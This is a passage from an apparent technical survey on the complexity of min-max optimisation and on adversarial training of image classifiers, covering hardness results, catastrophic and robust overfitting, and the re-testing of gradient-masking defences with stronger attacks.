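f(x*, y*) < f(x, y*) + ε for every allowed x within δ of x*, and

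f(x*, y*) > f(x*, y) − ε for every allowed y within δ of y*.

Here ε is a tolerance on the loss, not the limit on pixel changes. Neither player can gain as much as ε by moving a distance of δ or less.

The difficulty depends on how δ compares with G, the fastest rate at which f can change, and L, the fastest rate at which its gradient can change. The table gives the ranges that Daskalakis and colleagues analyse, with example values for G = L = 1, ε = 0.01 and 100 variables, each between 0 and 1.

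| Range of δ | Example | Does a solution exist? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| below ε/G | below 0.01 | Every allowed point is one | None |
| from √(ε/L) to just under √(2ε/L) | 0.10 to 0.14 | Always | PPAD-complete, if constraints may be coupled |
| √d or more, for d variables | 10 or more | Not always | NP-hard to decide whether one exists |

Solutions always exist for δ below √(2ε/L) because ε is a loose tolerance for moves that short. For example, the loss sin(x + y) has no exact local Nash equilibrium, but a move of length δ from one of its peaks lowers the loss by at most δ²/2, which is less than ε, so the peak counts as an approximate equilibrium.

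The general proof that a local equilibrium exists uses Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves some point fixed. One step of projected gradient descent ascent is essentially such a map, and Daskalakis and colleagues show that its nearly fixed points are the local equilibria. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that the updates will reach it.

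PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In its model problem, we start at one end of a path in a graph and must find another end of a path. The graph is too large to write out, but a short program computes the neighbours of any node. Another end must exist because the path has to stop somewhere, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which the players' interests need not be opposed is also PPAD-complete.

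Minimisation is much easier. If the loss lies between −B and B, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to BL/ε. Each step lowers the loss, so the path cannot return to where it started, and the total possible decrease limits the number of steps. In a min-max problem the players' moves can cycle, as in the earlier examples, so the current value of f is a poor measure of progress.

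The 2020 hardness theorem applies only to coupled constraints, where the moves allowed to one player depend on the other's choice. In the proof, the constraints keep x and y close together. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) simplified the argument and showed that, with such constraints, the problem is hard even when the loss is quadratic in x and linear in y. In adversarial training, however, the permitted pixel changes do not depend on the network's weights. The theorem does not cover such independent constraints, known as product constraints.

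### The results of 2026

Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed the restriction in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026). They prove that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard when each player chooses freely from its own cube, with every variable between 0 and 1. At such a point, no allowed direction gives either player an improvement of more than ε, as estimated from its gradient. The loss is smooth, and the algorithm receives an explicit description of how to compute it and its gradient. Unless PPAD problems have efficient algorithms, no method can always find such a point in time polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε.

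The proof embeds one hard problem in another, using a loss that represents a logical circuit. A stationary point that transmits the circuit's signals correctly gives a solution to a PPAD-hard circuit problem, and one where a signal fails gives a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem. Finding any stationary point therefore solves one of the two.

Query complexity counts only how often an algorithm must evaluate f or its gradient. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) showed that with independent constraints, the number of queries can grow at least as fast as 2 to some fixed positive power of d, the number of variables, even when ε shrinks only as a fixed power of 1/d. Unlike the February result, this one does not depend on an unproven belief about PPAD, and it holds even if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between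 queries.

GDA uses only the gradients of the loss, so the bound applies to it for any step sizes and any number of steps per player's turn. The bound does not cover algorithms that use the formula for f, such as exact verifiers, which read a network's weights, but February's theorem does. On smooth losses, the usual kinds of local equilibrium must be stationary, so searching for one of those instead would be no easier.

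The loss functions in both proofs are elaborate, but two groups independently showed in June that the problem is also hard for simpler ones. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic losses with independent constraints, even if the loss contains no squares and each variable appears in at most three terms. The tolerance ε again shrinks as a fixed power of 1/d.

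*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for quadratic losses. It also proves that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium between two teams of two players is PPAD-complete when teammates share a goal but cannot coordinate their random choices. With one player on each side, the corresponding problem has an efficient algorithm.

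A loss made only of terms that multiply one of the defender's variables by one of the adversary's, such as x₁y₁, is linear in each player's variables and can be solved efficiently. The hard cases also contain products of two variables belonging to the same player, such as x₁x₂ and y₁y₂, which make the loss non-convex for the defender and non-concave for the adversary.

All of these results require the number of variables to grow. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026), Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues consider the smallest case, where each player controls one variable between 0 and 1. They prove that, in the worst case, any deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/√ε to find a point that one GDA step moves by less than ε. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies this lower bound by about 3.2.

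If the algorithm instead receives a program for f, the problem is CLS-hard. CLS is believed to be a smaller class than PPAD, and contains search problems in which some quantity improves at every step towards a solution. The October result is a much weaker obstacle than the others. In two dimensions, a search over a fine grid finds a solution with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², which is feasible at moderate accuracy. Ordinary minimisation in two variables is also CLS-hard at very high accuracy, so the October result does not show that min-max problems are harder than minimisation in two dimensions.

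Anagnostides and colleagues cite the February paper as a STOC 2026 paper, and STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The other four papers from 2026 are preprints. The two June papers agree on the quadratic result, which makes it somewhat more credible, although both build on the February paper's proof.

### Cases with guarantees

All these theorems concern the hardest functions in a class, and a trained network may be far from the hardest. Katz and colleagues make this point about their own result. They could prove several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each because their solver could ignore many of the units. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on small image classifiers and kept the best result for each picture. On average, these results overestimated the distance to the nearest harmful input by only 2.04% to 4.65%. Ordinary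 attacks can therefore come close to the true distance on small networks, but this does not show that they do so on large ones.

Some types of loss have guarantees that hold for every instance, and the best case is a loss f that is convex in x for every y and concave in y for every x. Bernasconi and colleagues note in the May paper that known algorithms can then find an ε-approximate *global* solution with a number of queries polynomial in d and log(1/ε), provided that each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set inside [0, 1]ᵈ and that f and its gradient each change at a rate of at most 1. The number of queries needed for k correct digits therefore grows polynomially in k, not exponentially.

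If f is concave in y but not convex in x, every local maximum over y is global, so φ(x) can be computed efficiently. Known algorithms find a local solution with a number of queries polynomial in d and 1/ε. Kalavasis and colleagues describe the aim in this case as finding a nearly stationary point of φ.

Guarantees are also possible without concavity. For the linear classifiers that Balcan and colleagues studied, a formula gives the worst attack directly. For classifiers based on quadratic polynomials, Marro and Lombardi cite a 2019 algorithm that efficiently either finds a harmful input or proves that the model is robust. Researchers have also proved guarantees for some overparametrised networks, which have many more weights than they need to fit their training data. But the loss of a deep classifier is in general neither convex in the weights nor concave in the input, so the guarantees for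 linear and quadratic classifiers do not apply to it.

### Why a local equilibrium would not bound φ(x)

Even with a fast method for finding local equilibria on every network of practical interest, the measured loss could be far too low, because the definition of a local equilibrium limits the adversary's gain only within a distance δ of y*.

In the worked example with two peaks, training stopped at (0, 0), where the reported loss was 0 and φ was 9. With x = 0, the adversary gains nothing until it moves y beyond 1, and with y = 0, the defender cannot do better than x = 0. The pair is therefore an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium for every positive ε and every δ up to 1, and a more accurate equilibrium solver would return the same point.

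In the example with 100 variables, the equilibrium condition lowers the upper bound on φ(x*) only slightly. The loss changes at a rate of at most 1, and the furthest attack may be a distance of 10 from y*, so φ(x*) is at most f(x*, y*) + 10 even without the condition. With δ = 0.14 and ε = 0.01, the condition means that the adversary gains less than 0.01 over the first 0.14 of that distance, which lowers the bound to f(x*, y*) + 9.87.

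To give a useful bound in general, δ would have to be large enough to cover all of Y. The adversary's half of the definition would then guarantee that φ(x*) is less than f(x*, y*) + ε. But checking that condition means showing that no attack in Y improves on y* by ε or more, and for ReLU networks this is as hard in general as finding the worst attack.

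## Experiments on image classifiers trained against weak or fixed attacks

The theory shows that alternating training can settle on a system whose true worst-case loss is far above the reported one, but not how often this happens in practice. Image classifiers are convenient for measuring this because researchers can train the same network several times, changing only the adversary, and then attack each copy with a stronger search than the one it trained against.

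### Attacks generated once and attacks regenerated each round

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) compared old and new attacks on MNIST. They attacked an undefended classifier with FGSM, a single-step attack, and retrained it on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked images. They then generated new attacks against the retrained classifier, retrained on those, and continued for 80 rounds. They kept the attacks from earlier rounds, so they could also test each classifier on those.

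The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each classifier got wrong. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale that Mądry and colleagues use.

| Classifier | Attacks from round 1 | Attacks from round 2 | Attacks from round 80 | Fresh attacks on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.5 | 80.6 | 12.2 | 98.5 |
| Retrained once | 1.7 | 89.8 | 10.2 | 89.8 |
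| Retrained twice | 68.1 | 2.2 | 9.2 | 68.6 |
| Retrained 80 times | 68.8 | 33.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

After one round, the classifier had an error rate of 1.7% on the attacks it had trained on, but 89.8% on new attacks generated by the same method. With a smaller limit of 0.1 on the changes to each image, the error rates were 1.0% and 43.5%.

After the second round, the attacks from the first round worked again. Retraining had replaced one weakness with another, much as the defender in the worked example moved back and forth between x = 0 and x = 3.

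The last row is more troubling, because after 80 rounds fresh attacks caused an error rate of only 3.1%, while attacks from the first round still caused 68.8%. The first-round attacks obey the same pixel limit, so the fresh search could have found them but didn't. This reversal appeared only at larger limits. At 0.1 and 0.2, fresh attacks still caused more errors than first-round ones. Regenerating attacks is therefore necessary, but it doesn't help much if the method that generates them is weak.

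### How training can weaken its own attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how a fresh attack can miss so much. A single-step attack uses the slope of the loss at the unaltered picture, as if the loss kept rising at that rate up to the pixel limit. Training against this attack can reach a low loss either by lowering φ(x), so that no allowed change does much harm, or by making the loss surface bend sharply close to each picture, so that the slope there is a poor guide to the loss further away. In the second case, f(x, ŷ) is near zero but φ(x) is large.

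Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate global minimum. It minimises the loss measured during training, so a better optimiser for the defender would not avoid it.

They found this outcome in Inception v3, a classifier that Kurakin and others had already trained against single-step attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each attack could change a pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 256. The table gives error rates in per cent. In the rows with gradient steps, the attacker computed the attack on the network under test and moved the picture towards the class with the lowest score. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the attack on a different network and then applies it to this one. The last row gives the error rate for the worst of several kinds of transferred attack, including FGSM and PGD.

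| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Most harmful transferred attack | 51.2 | 40.8 |

The second network was nearly as accurate on pictures altered by the attack it trained against as on unaltered pictures. But adding a small random step before the gradient step raised its error from 26.6% to 64.8%, because the random step moved the picture away from the sharply curved region. A random first step even worked better than a gradient first step, so the gradient at the original picture was a worse guide than a random direction.

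Other measurements in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* also indicate that training made the attacks themselves weaker. The single-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss found by a multi-step attack on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat loss surface does not explain the drop. Attacks computed on the trained network also did less harm to other networks.

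Their remedy was to compute some of the training attacks on other networks with fixed weights, so that the defender could not weaken those attacks by changing its own weights. For the larger Inception ResNet v2 network, this lowered the error under the most harmful transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%, not far above its 20.2% error on unaltered images. However, the random-step and multi-step attacks still worked about as well as before for an attacker with access to the defender's weights.

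Models trained against attacks from fixed networks can also be vulnerable to newer attacks. In an April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer transferred attack cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%. They add that training against multi-step attacks had by then surpassed their method.

Training on the random-step attack did not solve the problem either, at least in their version. An MNIST network trained this way classified over 90% of images correctly under that attack but only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

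### Catastrophic overfitting

Small changes to the single-step attack used in training can determine whether a network is fairly robust or not robust at all, as Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free*. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, networks trained with the random-step method of Tramèr and colleagues averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. When the training attack instead started from a uniformly random point in the whole allowed range and took a full step of size ε, average accuracy was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of under one point.

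Their results on CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255, are just as sensitive. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unaltered picture | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32 | 44.01 |
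| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The best single-step version trained in about 12 minutes and the seven-step version in 69, which is why researchers keep trying to make single-step training reliable.

The zeros come from a sudden collapse that Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting. In one run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% at about epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for the run's largest improvement.

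Until then, FGSM had been a good approximation, with the average PGD loss never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss. The change is clear in gradient alignment, which fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point nearby, and it is 1 if the loss is linear over the allowed range.

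Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a small network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had turned into an edge detector that amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Wong, Rice and Kolter detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training pictures at the end of each epoch. If accuracy under this attack suddenly drops, they stop training and keep the earlier weights. This recovers some robustness, but the network loses about 14 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures because training ends so early.

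### Why a random start helps, and for how long

Wong, Rice and Kolter suggested that random starts work by making the training attacks more varied. A single step of size ε from the original image changes almost every pixel by the full ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing every value in the ten-step PGD attacks to one end of the allowed range or the other. The resulting network was as robust as one trained with ordinary PGD (50.64% against 50.48%), so robustness did not require attacks with varied values inside the range.

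Their own explanation is that a random start makes the final change smaller, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With a step of 10/255, the start and the step partly cancel, and the projection cuts off the excess. The root-mean-square length of the change is then about 89% of the maximum, which matches a step of about 7/255 without a random start. With early stopping, training with that 7/255 step gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for training with a random start.

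*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that random starts help the network recover after a collapse begins. The paper tested single-step training without random starts that switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. The network collapsed and recovered several times and remained robust, while the usual random-start method failed after about 15,000 batches. The two explanations are compatible, since a shorter step could delay the collapse and a better attack could reverse it.

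In both accounts, random starts help but do not permanently solve the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70, so a short run can end before the collapse appears.

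Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. They also saw the collapse when training against two-step PGD at larger values of ε. On ImageNet, however, plain FGSM training did not collapse at ε of 2/255 or 4/255.

### Later work on the collapse

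*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it on a few training examples. As a remedy, it proposes penalising changes in the network's outputs on these abnormal attacks, which adds little computation.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which someone trains a network to respond to a hidden pattern. On this view, the single-step attack becomes the pattern, and the network responds correctly to that attack without becoming robust to others.

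In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a classifier's weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of them. As the current weights collapsed from 44% to 11% accuracy under ten-step PGD, the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%. Pan then tested points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The training loss therefore gives the defender almost no gradient to follow back to the averaged weights.

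Pan could not reliably predict the collapse from measurements taken once per epoch. More frequent measurements showed that the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. In one run, the collapse took only about 75 batches.

Pan also found that evaluating robustness with a weak attack can be misleading. Accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. An early-stopping rule based on the weaker attack would have registered an improvement.

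Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD drops sharply. The underlying training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none with them. With resets, its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks, averaged 50.45% over four runs. The remedy does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average also drifts. It also uses a stronger attack to decide when to reset, so it does not show that a defender can do without one.

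In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained models with more than twenty such methods under the same conditions, three times each. Pan is an author of both papers, so the comparison is independent only for other groups' methods. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, with standard deviations over the three runs.

| Training method | Accuracy under 50-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (seconds) |
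|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 42.49 ± 0.27 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 48.27 ± 5.33 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| ELLE | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 2,943 |
| LIET | 55.97 ± 0.19 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.17 ± 0.17 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

LIET, a single-step method that changes how training uses label information, nearly matched multi-step training under AutoAttack in less than half the time. The best fast methods therefore seem to avoid the collapse in this setting. However, these scores come from the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a collapse later in training would not affect them, which is why even plain FGSM scores well above zero.

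ELLE, which encourages the loss surface to be linear near each image, shows how this selection can go wrong. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give its standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. If those were the results, the selection rule chose a network in the 3% run that looked robust under PGD but had almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

### The case that PGD is enough

Mądry and colleagues concluded from their experiments that multi-step PGD solves the inner problem well enough. They took individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed range around each, and continued every run until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD.

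The runs ended at many different local maxima. These were about as far apart as random points would be, and the directions from the picture to different maxima were nearly perpendicular. Yet their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

If all the peaks have nearly the same height, which one the adversary finds makes little difference. This is close to the favourable condition in which every local maximum is global, unlike the worked example, where the peaks had heights 0 and 9.

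The networks' accuracy supports this interpretation, with one qualification. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network classified 93.2% of pictures correctly under a single 40-step run per picture and 90.4% under the best of 20 runs. For nearly 3% of pictures, one run missed a harmful change that another found, so small differences in height can matter when they determine whether the label changes.

Transferred attacks, which offer a further check, were weaker than direct ones on MNIST. Accuracy was 95.7% when the attacker used an independently trained copy of the network and 89.3% under the strongest direct attack. Transferred attacks were stronger than direct ones against the network trained on single-step attacks that Tramèr and colleagues studied, because that network's own gradients misled the attacker.

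All 100,000 starts still use the same kind of search. If none of them reaches a higher peak, we can be 95% confident that the starting points leading to a higher peak make up less than about 0.003% of the allowed range. But a colour picture in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 adjustable values, and a harmful region could occupy a much smaller share of the range and still be reachable by a different method. Such a region would be one of the isolated peaks that Mądry and colleagues do not rule out.

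For very small networks, an exact calculation can show whether an attack has missed a harmful change. Wong, Rice and Kolter ran one on an MNIST network trained with PGD, at ε = 0.1. Accuracy was 97.66% under PGD and 96.7% under the exact method, so PGD had missed a harmful change for about 1% of the images. At ε = 0.3, and on larger networks, the calculation took too long.

These experiments are good evidence that multi-step attacks work as a training method on small images, but they do not establish that the reported loss equals φ(x).

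### When robustness falls only on new pictures

Robustness can also decline even when the attacks used in training remain effective. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). They generated new multi-step attacks for every batch, and accuracy under attack kept improving on the training images, but after a certain point it declined on test images.

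Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of the inner search, and a PGD attack on the *training* images reveals it immediately. In robust overfitting, the inner search may be working well, but the network's robustness on the training images does not carry over to others. Robust overfitting also develops gradually. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) draws this contrast.

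Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse, but training for more than 30 epochs still slightly reduced robustness on test images. This supports treating the collapse and the decline from longer training as separate problems.

Rice, Wong and Kolter recommend early stopping, which here means keeping the weights that perform best under attack on held-out images. They found that it matched the gains of almost all the recent refinements to adversarial training they examined. Some apparent progress on the min-max problem may therefore have come from when training stopped.

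*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang et al., 2023) attributes robust overfitting to a loss of balance between the defender and the adversary. The overfitting tends to follow a planned reduction in the defender's step size. Smaller steps let the defender fit finer details of the training set, including non-robust features that an allowed change can reverse. The adversary's strength stays the same, so the adversary no longer stops the defender from memorising those features. Wang and colleagues reduced the overfitting by limiting the defender or strengthening the attack, as their explanation predicts.

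*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* links both the gradual decline and the sudden collapse to the loss of features that several classes share, such as those common to different kinds of vehicle. This link is a correlation, and a collapsed network differs from a healthy one in many other ways.

Results in *FastAT Benchmark* also suggest that robustness depends on more than the adversary. Averaging the weights during PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%. This gain was larger than many that researchers have obtained by changing the attack, even though averaging does not strengthen the inner search.

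### Updating the defender with the adversary's reply in mind

The standard update holds the attack fixed while the defender moves. Hamm and Mehra tested an update that takes the adversary's reply into account. If the attack is a single gradient step of size η, a change in x also changes the attack, and the chain rule adds a second term to the defender's gradient. They show that this is equivalent to minimising

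f(x, y) + (γ/2) ‖∂f/∂y‖²,

where γ is proportional to η. The extra term penalises a loss that is sensitive to changes in the attack. Fiez and colleagues' later method differentiates through the whole search, and this is in effect the version for one step.

The table compares the two updates' error rates (%) on MNIST, first under fresh attacks and then under the most harmful of the fresh and stored attacks in the test.

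| Pixel limit (scale −1 to 1) | Alternating: fresh | Alternating: worst | Minimax-aware: fresh | Minimax-aware: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 15.7 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.5 | 2.6 | 22.1 |

The minimax-aware update had the lower worst-case error at three of the four limits, but it did slightly worse at three of the four under fresh attacks alone. Its advantage was mainly against old attacks that the fresh search had missed.

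These tests used only single-step attacks, which is a weakness because the penalty reduces the gradients that such attacks follow. Hamm and Mehra therefore also trained a separate neural network to produce harmful changes within the same pixel limits. Against the minimax-aware classifier, this network caused an error rate of 49.8% at a limit of 0.1 and at least 95.6% at the larger limits, so the earlier figures of 2.5% to 22.1% had greatly understated the worst case.

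In another experiment, Hamm and Mehra trained classifiers against this attack network, once with plain alternating updates and once with the extra term. The two classifiers did about equally well at limits of 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.4, the attack network caused an error rate of 89.7% with plain alternating updates and 36.4% with the extra term. But on CIFAR-10, the two methods performed similarly.

The minimax-aware update can help when the adversary is powerful, but the evidence for a large benefit comes from MNIST. The choice of attack made a bigger difference than the update did.

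### Whether the loss is at fault

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that even a perfect inner search would maximise the wrong objective. The adversary maximises the cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct label. A classifier makes a mistake when some other label has a higher probability, so the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy may not cause a mistake even when another perturbation would.

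Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes. One attack lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.35 and spreads the rest evenly, so each wrong label gets about 0.07. The network still classifies the image correctly, with a loss of −ln 0.35 = 1.05. Another attack leaves the correct label at 0.45 but raises one wrong label to 0.50, which causes a misclassification with a loss of only 0.80. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy therefore selects the first attack and misses the misclassification.

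With ten classes, this can happen whenever the loss is between ln 2 (0.69) and ln 10 (2.30). Below that range, the classifier must be correct because the correct label has more than half the probability, and above it the classifier must be wrong because the correct label has less than a tenth. With only two classes, both limits equal ln 2, so the problem does not arise.

The cross-entropy is still a reasonable target for the defender, because a low enough value guarantees a correct answer. Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. For each wrong label, the adversary looks for the change that most increases that label's score relative to the correct one, then keeps the most harmful change. The defender minimises the cross-entropy on the image with that change. The researchers report that this attack matched and sometimes beat leading attacks, and that training with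 it avoided robust overfitting while giving robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training.

Robustness was comparable but not much higher, which suggests that the choice of loss is only part of the problem. Mądry and colleagues had also tried an attack with a loss based on the difference between label scores, and it caused no more mistakes than cross-entropy PGD. On CIFAR-10, their network got 46.8% right under 30 steps of that attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of cross-entropy PGD.

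More recent results support the objection more strongly. In *FastAT Benchmark*, the network trained with PGD and averaged weights classified 55.05% of images correctly under ten-step PGD and 54.17% under 50-step PGD, but 50.49% under AutoAttack. More steps on the same loss made little difference. AutoAttack includes attacks that do not maximise cross-entropy, which may explain part of the larger drop, though its search methods also differ.

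The objection cannot explain the most severe failures, which a better search was enough to reveal. When a network collapses during single-step training, PGD finds harmful changes for nearly every image using the same cross-entropy loss. The old attacks in Hamm and Mehra's experiment also came from that loss.

### What small changes to pictures leave out

These experiments separate problems that usually occur together. Hamm and Mehra held the attack method and pixel limit fixed and varied the age of the attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter changed only the starting point and length of the single attack step, and accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 46%. Since the allowed set Y stayed the same within each comparison, the hidden failures came from the search or from the choice of stored attacks.

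This control requires a very restricted adversary. The limit on pixel changes has to be small so that the correct label stays the same. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary that can change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey. Real opponents can also, for example, rotate an object or change the lighting, and Tramèr and colleagues say that robustness to small pixel changes is not the end goal for secure machine learning.

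Small changes also make the search unusually easy. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, gradient alignment started at about 0.85 in an untrained network, so a single step was a good attack at first. Larger disturbances can cause different kinds of failure. A gust from the left may push a flying robot into one tower and a gust from the right into another, and no small change to the first gust leads to the second. The finding that PGD's peaks have similar heights gives little reason to expect the same for these larger disturbances.

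An adversary can attack each picture separately, and the image classifier answers once. But the order of events matters for an aircraft in wind, because each gust changes the position from which the controller must respond to the next. The worst disturbance may therefore be a sequence of gusts that are each harmless on their own.

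## Re-testing defences with stronger attacks and exact methods

Most of the experiments on image classifiers changed the adversary during training, so they compared different networks. Researchers can also keep a trained network's weights x fixed and improve only the search for y. The true worst-case loss φ(x) then stays the same, so any increase in the measured loss is loss that the earlier search missed.

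### Gradient masking and its warning signs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to the papers, all nine held up against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

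The masking came from the design of the defences, and it took three forms.

- **Missing or wrong gradients.** Some defences include a step such as rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass, but uses the slope of a smooth substitute in the backward pass. If the step is a filter that returns nearly the same picture, it is often enough to pretend that the filter does nothing.
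- **Random gradients.** Some defences resize the picture or switch off units at random, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the average. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws. For one defence, ten draws were enough.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences run a long optimisation loop on each picture before classifying it. The gradient through the whole loop shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control, so the attacker replaces the loop with a simpler function when computing gradients.

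The table gives accuracy under attack for some of these defences. Each re-test used only the kind and size of change covered in the original paper.

| Defence | Data | Original test (%) | Re-test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones) | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Removing and rebuilding parts of the picture | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
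| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| PixelDefend (moves the picture towards ones that a generative model rates as likely) | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

Mądry and colleagues' PGD training was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level.

They also list five warning signs of masking:

1. A single-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
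2. An attack that does not use the network's gradients does better than one that does.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
4. Random sampling finds harmful changes where the gradient search finds none.
5. Raising the limit ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

A search that reliably found the worst case could not produce these results. For example, a larger ε only adds moves to the allowed set Y, so φ(x) cannot fall. With no limit on ε, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else.

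The original results for thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. The adversarially trained version had 80% accuracy under the designers' gradient attack, but only 67% under attacks transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete, so a defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients.

### Searching without gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap φ(x) − f(x, ŷ), averaged over pictures. A stronger attack gives a lower bound on this gap.

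Their stronger attack, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), needs only the network's outputs:

1. Draw a random direction v by setting every entry to +1 or −1.
2. Evaluate the loss at y + δv and at y − δv, for a small fixed distance δ.
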